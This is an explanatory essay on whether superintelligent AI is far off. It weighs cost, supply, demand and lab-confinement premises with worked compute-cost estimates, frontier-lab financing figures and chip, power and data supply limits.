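# Is superintelligent AI far off? How to judge the argument from cost, resources and demand

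## The argument, taken apart

Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists yet. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is less demanding and means an AI system about as capable as a skilled human at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) defines it as a computer system as capable as humans at any task. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick says AGI need only cover most of the tasks that people can do on a computer.

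It is unclear how long after AGI superintelligence would arrive. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey, conducted before today's models existed, that asked experts how soon after human-level AI there would be machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Answers varied widely (the standard deviation on the thirty-year question was 35 percentage points), so a forecast date for AGI is weak evidence about the date of superintelligence.

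In the argument about cost, training means making a model, and inference means running it afterwards to do work. Both use compute, which can mean the amount of calculation or the chips that perform it. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs.

### Four premises and two conclusions

Some people expect superintelligence to be far off because of money and materials, even if it is possible in principle. Their argument has four premises: superintelligence is expensive, it is slow to build, few customers will pay for it, and it would stay inside the labs that make it.

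The cost premise has been around for a while. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, warned that AI companies' growing bills for computing and data would be hard to sustain, especially if investors lost their enthusiasm. Investment continued, and by May 2026 capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to the research group Epoch AI. Its article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) raises much the same worry at the new scale, calling the growth of compute "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". But the article does not support the idea of a sudden stop, since chips will keep improving and labs can keep training new models with a fixed amount of compute.

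Most of the delay comes from construction. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). An essay in the science magazine Nautilus goes further, arguing against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who has written of robot factories spreading across the Nevada desert. According to the essay, nobody can increase production of a high-end product without also increasing production of every component, which requires permits, transport and a lot of slow human work.

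As for demand, some buyers already balk at today's prices. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks cannot justify paying for Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's leading models. People who hold the demand premise expect this reluctance to grow, because most customers have no problem that only a superintelligence could solve.

The last premise, confinement, is that the system would be used only inside the lab that made it, because of cost or by choice. Some models are already confined this way for a time. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of its model Claude had made progress on an old problem in number theory. The mathematics left the company even though the model didn't, which is a first sign that confining a system does not by itself confine its effects.

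People draw two conclusions from these premises, often together: that superintelligence will arrive late, and that it will have little effect when it does. In 2023, Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, separated such claims. They listed technical obstacles that make powerful AI hard to reach, and social and economic obstacles that could limit its impact even if the technology kept improving. The four premises divide in a similar way.

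| Premise | Does it support late arrival? | Does it support little effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Yes, if training costs more than anyone will finance | Yes, if inference costs too much for wide use |
| Slow to build | Yes | No |
| Few will pay | Yes, because weak sales leave less money for the next model | Yes, because there are fewer users |
| Stays in the labs | Barely, and only through lost sales | Yes, if the effects depend on outside use |

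A common mistake in the cost row is to judge the effect of superintelligence by the cost of training alone. Training is one large bill, while inference is a small bill for every use. A model could be very expensive to train but cheap to run, in which case it would come late and then spread fast. Or a lab might reach superintelligence soon, but with a system so expensive to run that it was worth using on only a few problems.

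Building the AI slowly would not change its effect, except by giving everyone else longer to prepare. But the claim that it would have little effect can be supported on other grounds. In an example from Ramani and Wang, AI makes writing a hundred times faster but construction no faster. The economy might then only double, because people still need buildings and essays can't replace them. That bottleneck could limit the effect of even a cheap, widely available AI.

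The argument from cost also has at least two unstated premises. One is that a system can do much in the world only if outsiders buy it. Another is that nothing short of superintelligence is worth worrying about. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) found that unstated premises were common in the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It used language models to reconstruct their arguments, and for 76% of the 1,943 conclusions extracted, the supporting argument contained at least one premise the speaker had never stated.

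Optimists disagree about confinement. The podcast study includes an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable partly because breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry and leave no one with a lasting advantage. This is nearly the opposite of the confinement premise. Either view may be right, but an optimist can't consistently rely on both.

### The reply from dependence

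The counter-view starts from how people behave around AI that already exists. They trust it, give it more of their work, and come to depend on it, meaning they rely on it so heavily for work or decisions that doing without it becomes difficult or impossible. People make two different arguments from this behavior.

One form of the objection is that dependence makes weaker systems dangerous sooner. If a hospital or a ministry cannot function without an AI system, the system's errors or misuse can do great harm while it is still far from superintelligent. This is compatible with all four premises. Superintelligence may well be late, expensive and confined to a lab, but its arrival is the wrong event to wait for if serious harm can come first. O'Shaughnessy, who doubts that superintelligence is near, accepts a mild version, that AI need not be superintelligent to pose serious policy problems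 such as disinformation and wider inequality. Those harms are real but far short of catastrophe, and anyone who holds the stronger version has to show how dependence could make them catastrophic.

Dependence on AI could also speed up its development. People who rely on AI buy more of it, and the revenue buys compute to train the next model. This would weaken the premises about cost and demand, and so the conclusion that superintelligence will arrive late. Consistent with this, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that such growth gives Anthropic and OpenAI the means to secure a larger share of the world's compute. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* argues more generally that the more tasks people can delegate to AI systems, the stronger their incentive to create them. However, revenue is evidence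 that customers use AI, not necessarily that they depend on it, since those who could easily stop using it pay the same price.

Each form of the argument needs its own answer, because one can fail without the other. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) notes a complaint by several authors that critics misread arguments for catastrophic risk as a single chain, which one broken link would defeat, when the arguments describe several paths. The complaint applies here, because a collapse in AI revenue next year would badly damage the claim about faster development but leave the claim about weaker systems about as strong as before.

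### Measuring the distance: compute and Q

To estimate how expensive or slow superintelligence would be to build, we need a measure of how much is left to build. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, but the size of a training run is its total FLOP. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or a 5 followed by 26 zeros. Labs disclose little about their newer models, so the true record is probably higher. By Epoch AI's count, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total.

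Raw FLOP leave out half of the story, because researchers keep finding better methods. Algorithmic progress means reaching the same ability with less compute. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × gain from algorithmic progress

Suppose a lab uses ten times as much physical compute as in its previous run, along with new methods that need only a quarter as much compute for the same result. The algorithmic gain is 4, so effective compute has grown 40-fold. Someone who counts only physical compute would put the growth at 10-fold.

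We can then express the distance to superintelligence as a single number, the requirement factor Q, which is how many times more effective compute superintelligence would need than the largest training runs of 2026. Nobody knows its value, and people disagree about whether it is small, huge or meaningless.

Q could be below 1. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that approaches to AI other than today's would probably need far less compute, in which case existing data centres may already be big enough and only the idea is missing. At the other extreme, Dettmers argues from the physical reality of computation in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. If that title is right, no Q that anyone could reach is large enough. *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a 2025 text that regards superintelligence as a grave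 danger, acknowledges that nobody knows whether minor adjustments to current techniques would be enough or the field needs new insights, which would take an unknown time to find. If an insight is missing, Q is a little misleading, because it expresses as a quantity of compute something that compute alone may not provide.

The worked examples from here on use two values of Q, 100 and 10,000, neither of which is an estimate. With Grok 4 as the baseline and no better methods, Q = 100 means a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and Q = 10,000 means 5 × 10³⁰. A tenfold algorithmic gain would cut the physical compute in each case to a tenth. The larger value matches the whole growth in training compute since 2020, and the smaller one matches half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Comparing results at two values this far apart helps show whether a conclusion depends on a guess about Q.

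### Where AI stands in December 2026

The best single marker of present ability is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found working with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it, and a separate check by Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, finished without errors. Hardly anyone had expected a proof so soon. In August,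 when the unreleased Claude model raised the proven share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem itself was no closer to a solution. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem (a short list with million-dollar prizes, including the Riemann hypothesis) would be solved by the end of the year.

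A result like this is still not superintelligence, because the definition requires nearly all intellectual work and mathematics is only one part of that. Opinions differ on how much ability in mathematics indicates about ability in other work. Williams quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI danger, calling the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", but also presents the alternative view that this kind of ability may not reach far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding. Current models are uneven even between those two. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that OpenAI's model set a record in mathematics but trailed an Anthropic model at software. Mollick judges Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. When asked to recreate a famous literature course in an engaging way, it first produced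 an accurate but joyless website, and it did not notice the problem until Mollick complained. Hong (2026) tested six models on ordinary research work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for a human employee. The proof does count heavily against anyone who bases a long timeline on some particular intellectual feat that AI supposedly cannot manage, but it does not provide a value for Q.

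### The order of the questions

Koçak and colleagues found that opposing sides on AI risk disagree about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. Looking up the latest figures will therefore not settle the argument. It helps to examine the causal steps one at a time, with the questions about timing before the questions about effect.

1. What would superintelligence cost, and can anyone finance it?
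2. Can industry supply the chips, the power and the data? Money is no help if nobody can deliver the parts.
3. Will anyone pay for the result? Investors can carry a lab for some years, but in the end sales have to.
4. If money or supply falls short, how long is the delay? "Slower" and "far off" are different claims, and the step from one to the other needs arithmetic.
5. Can AI get round a shortage of compute by improving its own algorithms? A yes here could undo much of what the answers on cost and supply seemed to establish.
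6. What dates follow when Q is 100 and when it is 10,000, and how do they compare with published forecasts?
7. Would staying inside the lab limit what a superintelligence does to the world outside?
8. Do trust and dependence bring the danger forward? This needs an answer even if every earlier one has gone the sceptic's way.

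## Estimate the cost and whether it can be financed

To price a training run, start with the number of FLOP it needs. Dividing by what one chip delivers in an hour gives the hours of chip time, and multiplying by the hourly rent gives the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP needed ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

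Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a lab gets in practice, and the 3,600 turns seconds into hours.

### A worked price

For example, a lab might plan a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the size of Grok 4's. It would rent Nvidia H100s, or similar chips, for 100 days at $2 an hour each. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and utilisation would be 40%.

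1. At 40% utilisation, a chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
2. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so each chip delivers about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP over the run.
3. Dividing 2 × 10²⁹ by that figure gives about 58 million chips.
4. Each chip costs $4,800 to rent (2,400 hours at $2), so the whole run costs about $280 billion.

The choice of 100 days affects the number of chips but not the cost. A lab that could wait 200 days would need 29 million chips and pay the same $280 billion.

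No lab was using close to 58 million chips at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was then using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and the estimates for five of the top developers add up to about 6.1 million. The $2 rent assumes that somebody else owns the chips and can find work for them during the rest of the year. If the owner had no other customers, the lab would have to pay for the idle months too, and renting 58 million chips all year at that price would cost about $1 trillion.

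The same calculation for the two illustrative values of Q gives very different answers:

| Run | FLOP with no better methods | H100-class chips for 100 days | Cost | Cost after a tenfold algorithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q = 100 | 5 × 10²⁸ | 14 million | $69 billion | $7 billion |
| Worked example (Q = 400) | 2 × 10²⁹ | 58 million | $280 billion | $28 billion |
| Q = 10,000 | 5 × 10³⁰ | 1.4 billion | $6.9 trillion | $690 billion |

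So the cost premise is only as strong as the guess about Q. One very well-funded company could pay for the cheapest run in the table, but the most expensive would take about seven years of the whole industry's capital spending at the 2026 rate.

The other inputs matter less than Q, but they can change the cost a lot. Rents have risen since Epoch AI used about $2 an hour as the going rate for OpenAI's 2024 training. By mid-October 2026 an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices the worked example costs $380 billion and $490 billion respectively. The assumed utilisation of 40% may also be too high, and halving it to 20% would double the cost. For ordinary training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory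 and connections, Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35%. They assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, because much of that work is inference.

Newer chips lower the cost if their speed rises by a larger factor than their rent. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median listed rent of $5.45 an hour for the newest chips in November 2026. At that price, a new chip is cheaper per unit of work than an H100 at $2.74 if it does more than about twice as much work per hour. If it does five times as much, the run needs 12 million chips instead of 58 million and costs about $150 billion instead of $380 billion. But chip owners can capture some of the benefit by charging higher rents. The median rent for the newest group of chips was only $2.12 in October 2024, although the mix of chips on offer has changed since then.

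Labs can also cut training costs on their existing hardware by calculating with shorter, less precise numbers. Denain and Wu give the H800's speed as about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 8-bit numbers and 1.0 × 10¹⁵ for 16-bit ones. Training entirely in 8-bit instead of 16-bit, at the same utilisation, would therefore cut the cost by about a third.

### Experiments cost more than the final run

The formula covers only the cost of the final run, which produces the model a lab releases. Before that, the lab pays for smaller experiments, for generating training data, and for whole models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs.

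The $5 billion is a rough figure. It comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. OpenAI had also spread some research costs over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two. The cost of the final runs is also an estimate. For GPT-4.5, one of the models in the total, Epoch AI knew more about the cluster than about the FLOP used, so it multiplied the number of chips by the hours of training and the hourly price per chip. Its ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 an hour. Values near the middle (70,000 chips, 120 days, $2) give about $400 million.

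Two Chinese companies that went public in January 2026 show a similar pattern on much smaller budgets. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on research compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Three companies is a small sample, and the estimate for each is very uncertain, but all three spent most of the money on something other than the final run.

If the final run still accounted for about a tenth of research spending, as at OpenAI, a research programme with a $280 billion final run would cost $2.8 trillion. At MiniMax's share, the programme would cost $1.2 trillion. I would not rely heavily on either figure, since the shares come from runs that were hundreds of times cheaper, and a lab facing costs this large might cut its experiments first.

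The split also makes a second superintelligence cheaper than the first. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what worked at the frontier can skip much of the exploration and copy the result for a fraction of the original cost.

Current budgets are far below these sums. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and in 2025 it split its compute about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI. If that split still holds and final runs still take a tenth of the research half, OpenAI's final runs in 2026 will cost about $2.5 billion, less than a hundredth of the cost of the worked example.

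### How Anthropic borrowed for chips and buildings

A lab can spend more than it has in cash if investors will finance the rest. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the financing of Anthropic's November 2025 plan to put $50 billion into American computing infrastructure. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then below $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion of debt to the build-out, most of it for chips.

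The chip deal works like this:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease more than a gigawatt's worth of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, for five years.
2. A company that exists only for this deal borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, led by funds under the investment firm Apollo.
3. That company buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion due out by summer 2027.
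4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, the racks serve as collateral, and the chip company Broadcom, which gains from TPU sales, makes good part of the loss.

The debt comes in three tranches, or layers, with different risks:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
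| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding, and the racks sold for $10 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders, who are owed $30 billion, would get all $10 billion. Broadcom would pay them the remaining $20 billion, which is within its reported limit of $29 billion, and the B lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would owe nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion of their $4.5 billion.

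That risk explains the higher rate on tranche B. The gap is 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's guarantee could be worth at most that much to the A2 lenders, because the gap also reflects the fact that they are repaid first.

Five project companies have together borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for the chips, one each, with a total computing capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. They will rent the buildings to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which will supply the space to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even so, the $3.2 billion of debt for one site, Lake Mariner, has an interest rate of 7.75% a year. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are allowing for construction delays and the limits on Google's promise.

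Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The deals show that a young company can get more than five times its annualised revenue in infrastructure debt. They are weaker evidence of how far lenders trust the lab itself, because Broadcom backs 87% of the chip debt. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, that would take nearly $700 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion of it to back the same share. It is unclear whether lenders would accept a guarantee that large from one company.

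Suppliers also lend to Anthropic more directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that cover chip rent. Their interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, which saves money now but leaves a larger debt later. At 9%, compounded yearly, each dollar borrowed grows to $1.54 after five years.

### What Anthropic has, spends and owes

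Anthropic then raised much more by selling shares. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its initial public offering had raised $93.5 billion, with $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that the public offering price was above the range Anthropic had proposed and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

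*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its history and still had $131 billion. Adding the money from the new shares gives about $250 billion, before fees and any spending since September. That is close to the $280 billion price of the worked example and more than three times the price of the run at Q = 100. But Anthropic could not spend all of it on one run, because it has other bills.

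Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. This includes the cost of serving customers as well as training. More than half, $9.9 billion, came in the third quarter, when Anthropic had to rent $5.0 billion of compute at short notice. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that such compute costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and that the main reasons for the quarter's $567 million operating loss were this compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

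The commitments are far larger than the expenses. In its amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. The total due by the end of 2030 averages about $106 billion a year. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045, at an average of about $30 billion a year.

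Some of this may never fall due. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion (24%) of the $895.4 billion total in the 2 November amendment was conditional or open to termination. The conditions include whether a supplier can find financing, buildings or regulatory approval. Only $4.3 billion of the conditional part was due in the first 12 months, so nearly all of the coming year's bill is firm.

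Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise. Kahn stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that they can leave at any time. By Sacra's account, Anthropic had only $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September. Some of its compute contracts may require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand falls short. How much this protects the company depends on how accurately it has estimated that percentile.

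OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to Epoch AI, so those companies and their lenders carry much of the upfront cost. Capital spending across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year, but Epoch AI points out that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. A lab with enough money could therefore grow for a while by taking a larger share of the compute others are already building.

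### Signs that the money could run short

By the autumn, two months after Epoch AI's case study, *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) reported growing fear and exasperation among the boom's financiers. On 25 October Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. He also predicted that many of the smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips would fail. Musk is not a neutral witness, because his company SpaceX competes with them for customers.

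The warning carries more weight because Anthropic acknowledges in its own filing that some suppliers depend on outside financing or credit support, and that if this becomes unavailable, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Cape Fear Advisors points to two such suppliers. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing, and Lambda has to secure a lease on a facility, or $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it ends. A lab with $250 billion could therefore still miss out on compute because a financially weaker company in its supply chain could not borrow.

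Trouble at Anthropic could also spread to the stronger companies behind it. Broadcom backs the debt that pays for the chips, Google backs the debt for the data centres, and both have bought shares in Anthropic. If Anthropic failed, each could lose a buyer, an investment and the money it had guaranteed, all at once.

Yet Anthropic sold its shares above the proposed range in November, about a month after Hoffman described the lenders' mood. Lenders have reason to worry before shareholders do, because they get only their interest if AI succeeds, while shareholders' gains have no upper limit. Investors can also favour a leading lab while avoiding its weaker suppliers. On this evidence, tighter credit would first delay some data centres and make others more expensive. Only a much broader loss of confidence would cut off the strongest labs, but a run costing trillions would need lenders as well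 as shareholders.

### Errors in reading the figures

Commitments are promises of future spending, but they are easily mistaken for money already spent. Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments is nearly 50 times its compute expense for the first nine months of 2026, and about half of it falls after 2030. A sceptic who cites the full figure as the cost of today's AI therefore overstates that cost. An enthusiast can't cite it as proof that the money exists, because much of it has to come from future sales.

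Adding up figures from headlines can also count the same chips twice. The $34.5 billion of debt pays for racks that Anthropic then leases, and its lease payments repay the debt. Anyone who adds the debt to Anthropic's lease commitments counts both the purchase and the repayments.

Treating today's spending as a ceiling is just as misleading. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in all of 2025, according to Epoch AI. It has raised so much since then that, within a year, that figure would have been a serious underestimate of what a lab of its size could afford. But recent growth is a poor guide to the long run. If OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget tripled every year, it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029, which is more than the whole industry's capital spending in 2026. Investors might pay for part of that increase in advance, but they would need to see revenue growing on a similar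 scale.

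## Check the supply of chips, power and data

Even with $280 billion in hand, a lab needs somebody to make the chips, somewhere to plug them in and something to train on. To check the supply, take each input separately and work out how large a training run it would allow by a given year if everything else were plentiful. The smallest answer sets the limit:

largest feasible run = the smallest of the runs that chips, power, data and latency would each allow

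Latency here means the unavoidable waiting time inside a training run. When growth reaches a limit, it stops if nobody can make more of the scarce input or find a substitute. If suppliers can slowly make more, growth continues at their pace, and the sceptic has shown only a delay.

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* applied this method. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, and the study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. The $280 billion run in the cost example uses the same amount of compute, so we can use it to check whether the supply of each input is sufficient.

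### Chips

A factory prints processors onto silicon wafers, other companies make stacks of fast memory, and a packaging plant joins the two into an AI chip. In 2024, packaging capacity and memory were scarce. The 2 million H100s that analysts expected that year would have used only about 5% of the capacity for that type of wafer at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. TSMC was also more than doubling its packaging capacity within a year. From plans like these, Epoch AI projected that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, enough to give one lab the equivalent of 20 million to 400 million H100s for a single training run in 2030.

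By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s in total, according to Epoch AI, and the world's stock had roughly tripled in a year. This measure weights chips by speed, so it rises faster than the number of chips.

The example run needs 58 million H100s for 100 days, and no lab could put the whole world's stock into one run. The 2024 study's best guess was that one lab could use 26% of it, assuming the best-supplied lab would hold about a third of the world's AI capacity and use 80% of that for training. At that share, the world would need about 220 million H100s, or 11 times the stock at the end of 2025. That would take a little over two years if the stock keeps tripling each year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projected slower growth of 2.3-fold a year, which would take about three years. Even 1.8-fold growth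 a year would be enough by the end of 2029.

### Power

OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Two years earlier the figure was about 2 kilowatts. The example run would need an enormous amount of power on 2025 hardware, but a lab could bring that down a long way by 2030:

1. At 1.1 kilowatts each, 58 million H100s need about 64 GW.
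2. Training for 300 days instead of 100 cuts this to 21 GW.
3. Calculating in 8-bit numbers throughout saves about a third, leaving 14 GW.
4. Chips have been getting about 1.28 times more energy-efficient each year. Four more years of that leave about 5 GW.

Published estimates are similar or higher. The 2024 study estimated 6 GW for a run of this size, and *AI in 2030* projects that the largest runs will need about 10 GW by 2030. *Scaling Intelligence*, a paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, gives a range of 4 to 16 GW for the largest single run in 2030. It starts from growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year and divides out the gains from more efficient chips and longer runs, which leaves power demand growing 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year from a little over 100 megawatts. This range is a forecast of demand, not evidence that 16 GW will be available, because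 the paper did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much.

The 2024 study estimated that a single campus could supply a training run with 1 to 5 GW, and several sites together with 2 to 45 GW. In its central case, American data-centre capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, of which one lab's largest run could use about 8 GW. Builders have since moved much faster. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual sites, counted 60 GW under construction and forecast that the world would add 50 GW in 2027 alone. The 2024 study's central case had the United States taking about six years to add that much.

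Getting enough electricity to one site is a much bigger obstacle than the world's total supply. A 300-day run at 5 GW uses 36 terawatt-hours. The International Energy Agency projects that all data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024, according to International Business Times' *Electricity is Emerging as the Next Constraint on America's AI Race* (2026). The run would use less than 4% of that 2030 total. But a lab needs those gigawatts in one place, or in a few places linked by fast connections. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but transmission lines take about ten, and by 2024 new American power plants were waiting about five years for a grid connection. Data-centre owners can avoid some of this wait by generating electricity on site.

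### Training data

Models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, a lab gets the most from its compute by using about 20 tokens for each parameter, or adjustable number, in the model. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Together these give a simple formula:

FLOP = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text. By the formula, that is enough for a run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is more than the run at Q = 100 needs. The example run would need about 820 trillion tokens, and the run at Q = 10,000 would need about 4,100 trillion. The formula squares the number of tokens, so ten times the data supports a run with a hundred times the compute.

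Text could run short soon. The largest known datasets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and *AI in 2030* reports that dataset size is growing 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a dataset would reach 500 trillion tokens around the start of 2028.

Labs have two main substitutes. Images, video and audio could multiply the stock of data by ten or more, although it is uncertain how much they would improve a model's reasoning. Models can also generate training data, which works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easier than producing it. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used tens of millions of human-made tokens to produce trillions of tokens for training its R1 model to reason.

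But by the 2024 study's rough calculation, generating a full dataset takes about as much compute as training on it, so the $280 billion run would cost about $560 billion. Models may also get worse if they train too heavily on their own output. If generated data works in most subjects, a shortage of human text makes training more expensive but doesn't stop it. If it works only where answers are easy to check, the shortage could limit the broad ability that superintelligence requires.

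### The latency limit

Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point. A model learns from data in batches, and it has to finish one batch and update before starting the next. Within each batch, the calculation passes through the model's layers in order. A lab can put more chips to work at once by using bigger batches, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns.

Suppose a lab trains one model in data centres across the United States. On a fibre-optic loop of 11,000 km, the signals for each update take at least 0.11 seconds, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the model trains on about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

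Delays between chips on the same site set a tighter limit. The 2024 study put it at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP with the hardware of the time, which is at least 15 times the size of the example run. The run at Q = 10,000 would take 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is inside that range, so a lab attempting it might need different networks or a different model design.

### Which input runs out first

The 2024 study's ranges for the largest run by 2030 were:

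| Input | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power runs out first, followed by chips. The run at Q = 100 (5 × 10²⁸ FLOP) is near the low end of most of these ranges and looks feasible. The run at Q = 10,000 would need more power than the highest estimate of supply, and it is at the very top of the range for chips. A tenfold algorithmic gain would reduce it to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which might be feasible across several sites. The supply premise therefore depends on Q about as much as the cost premise does.

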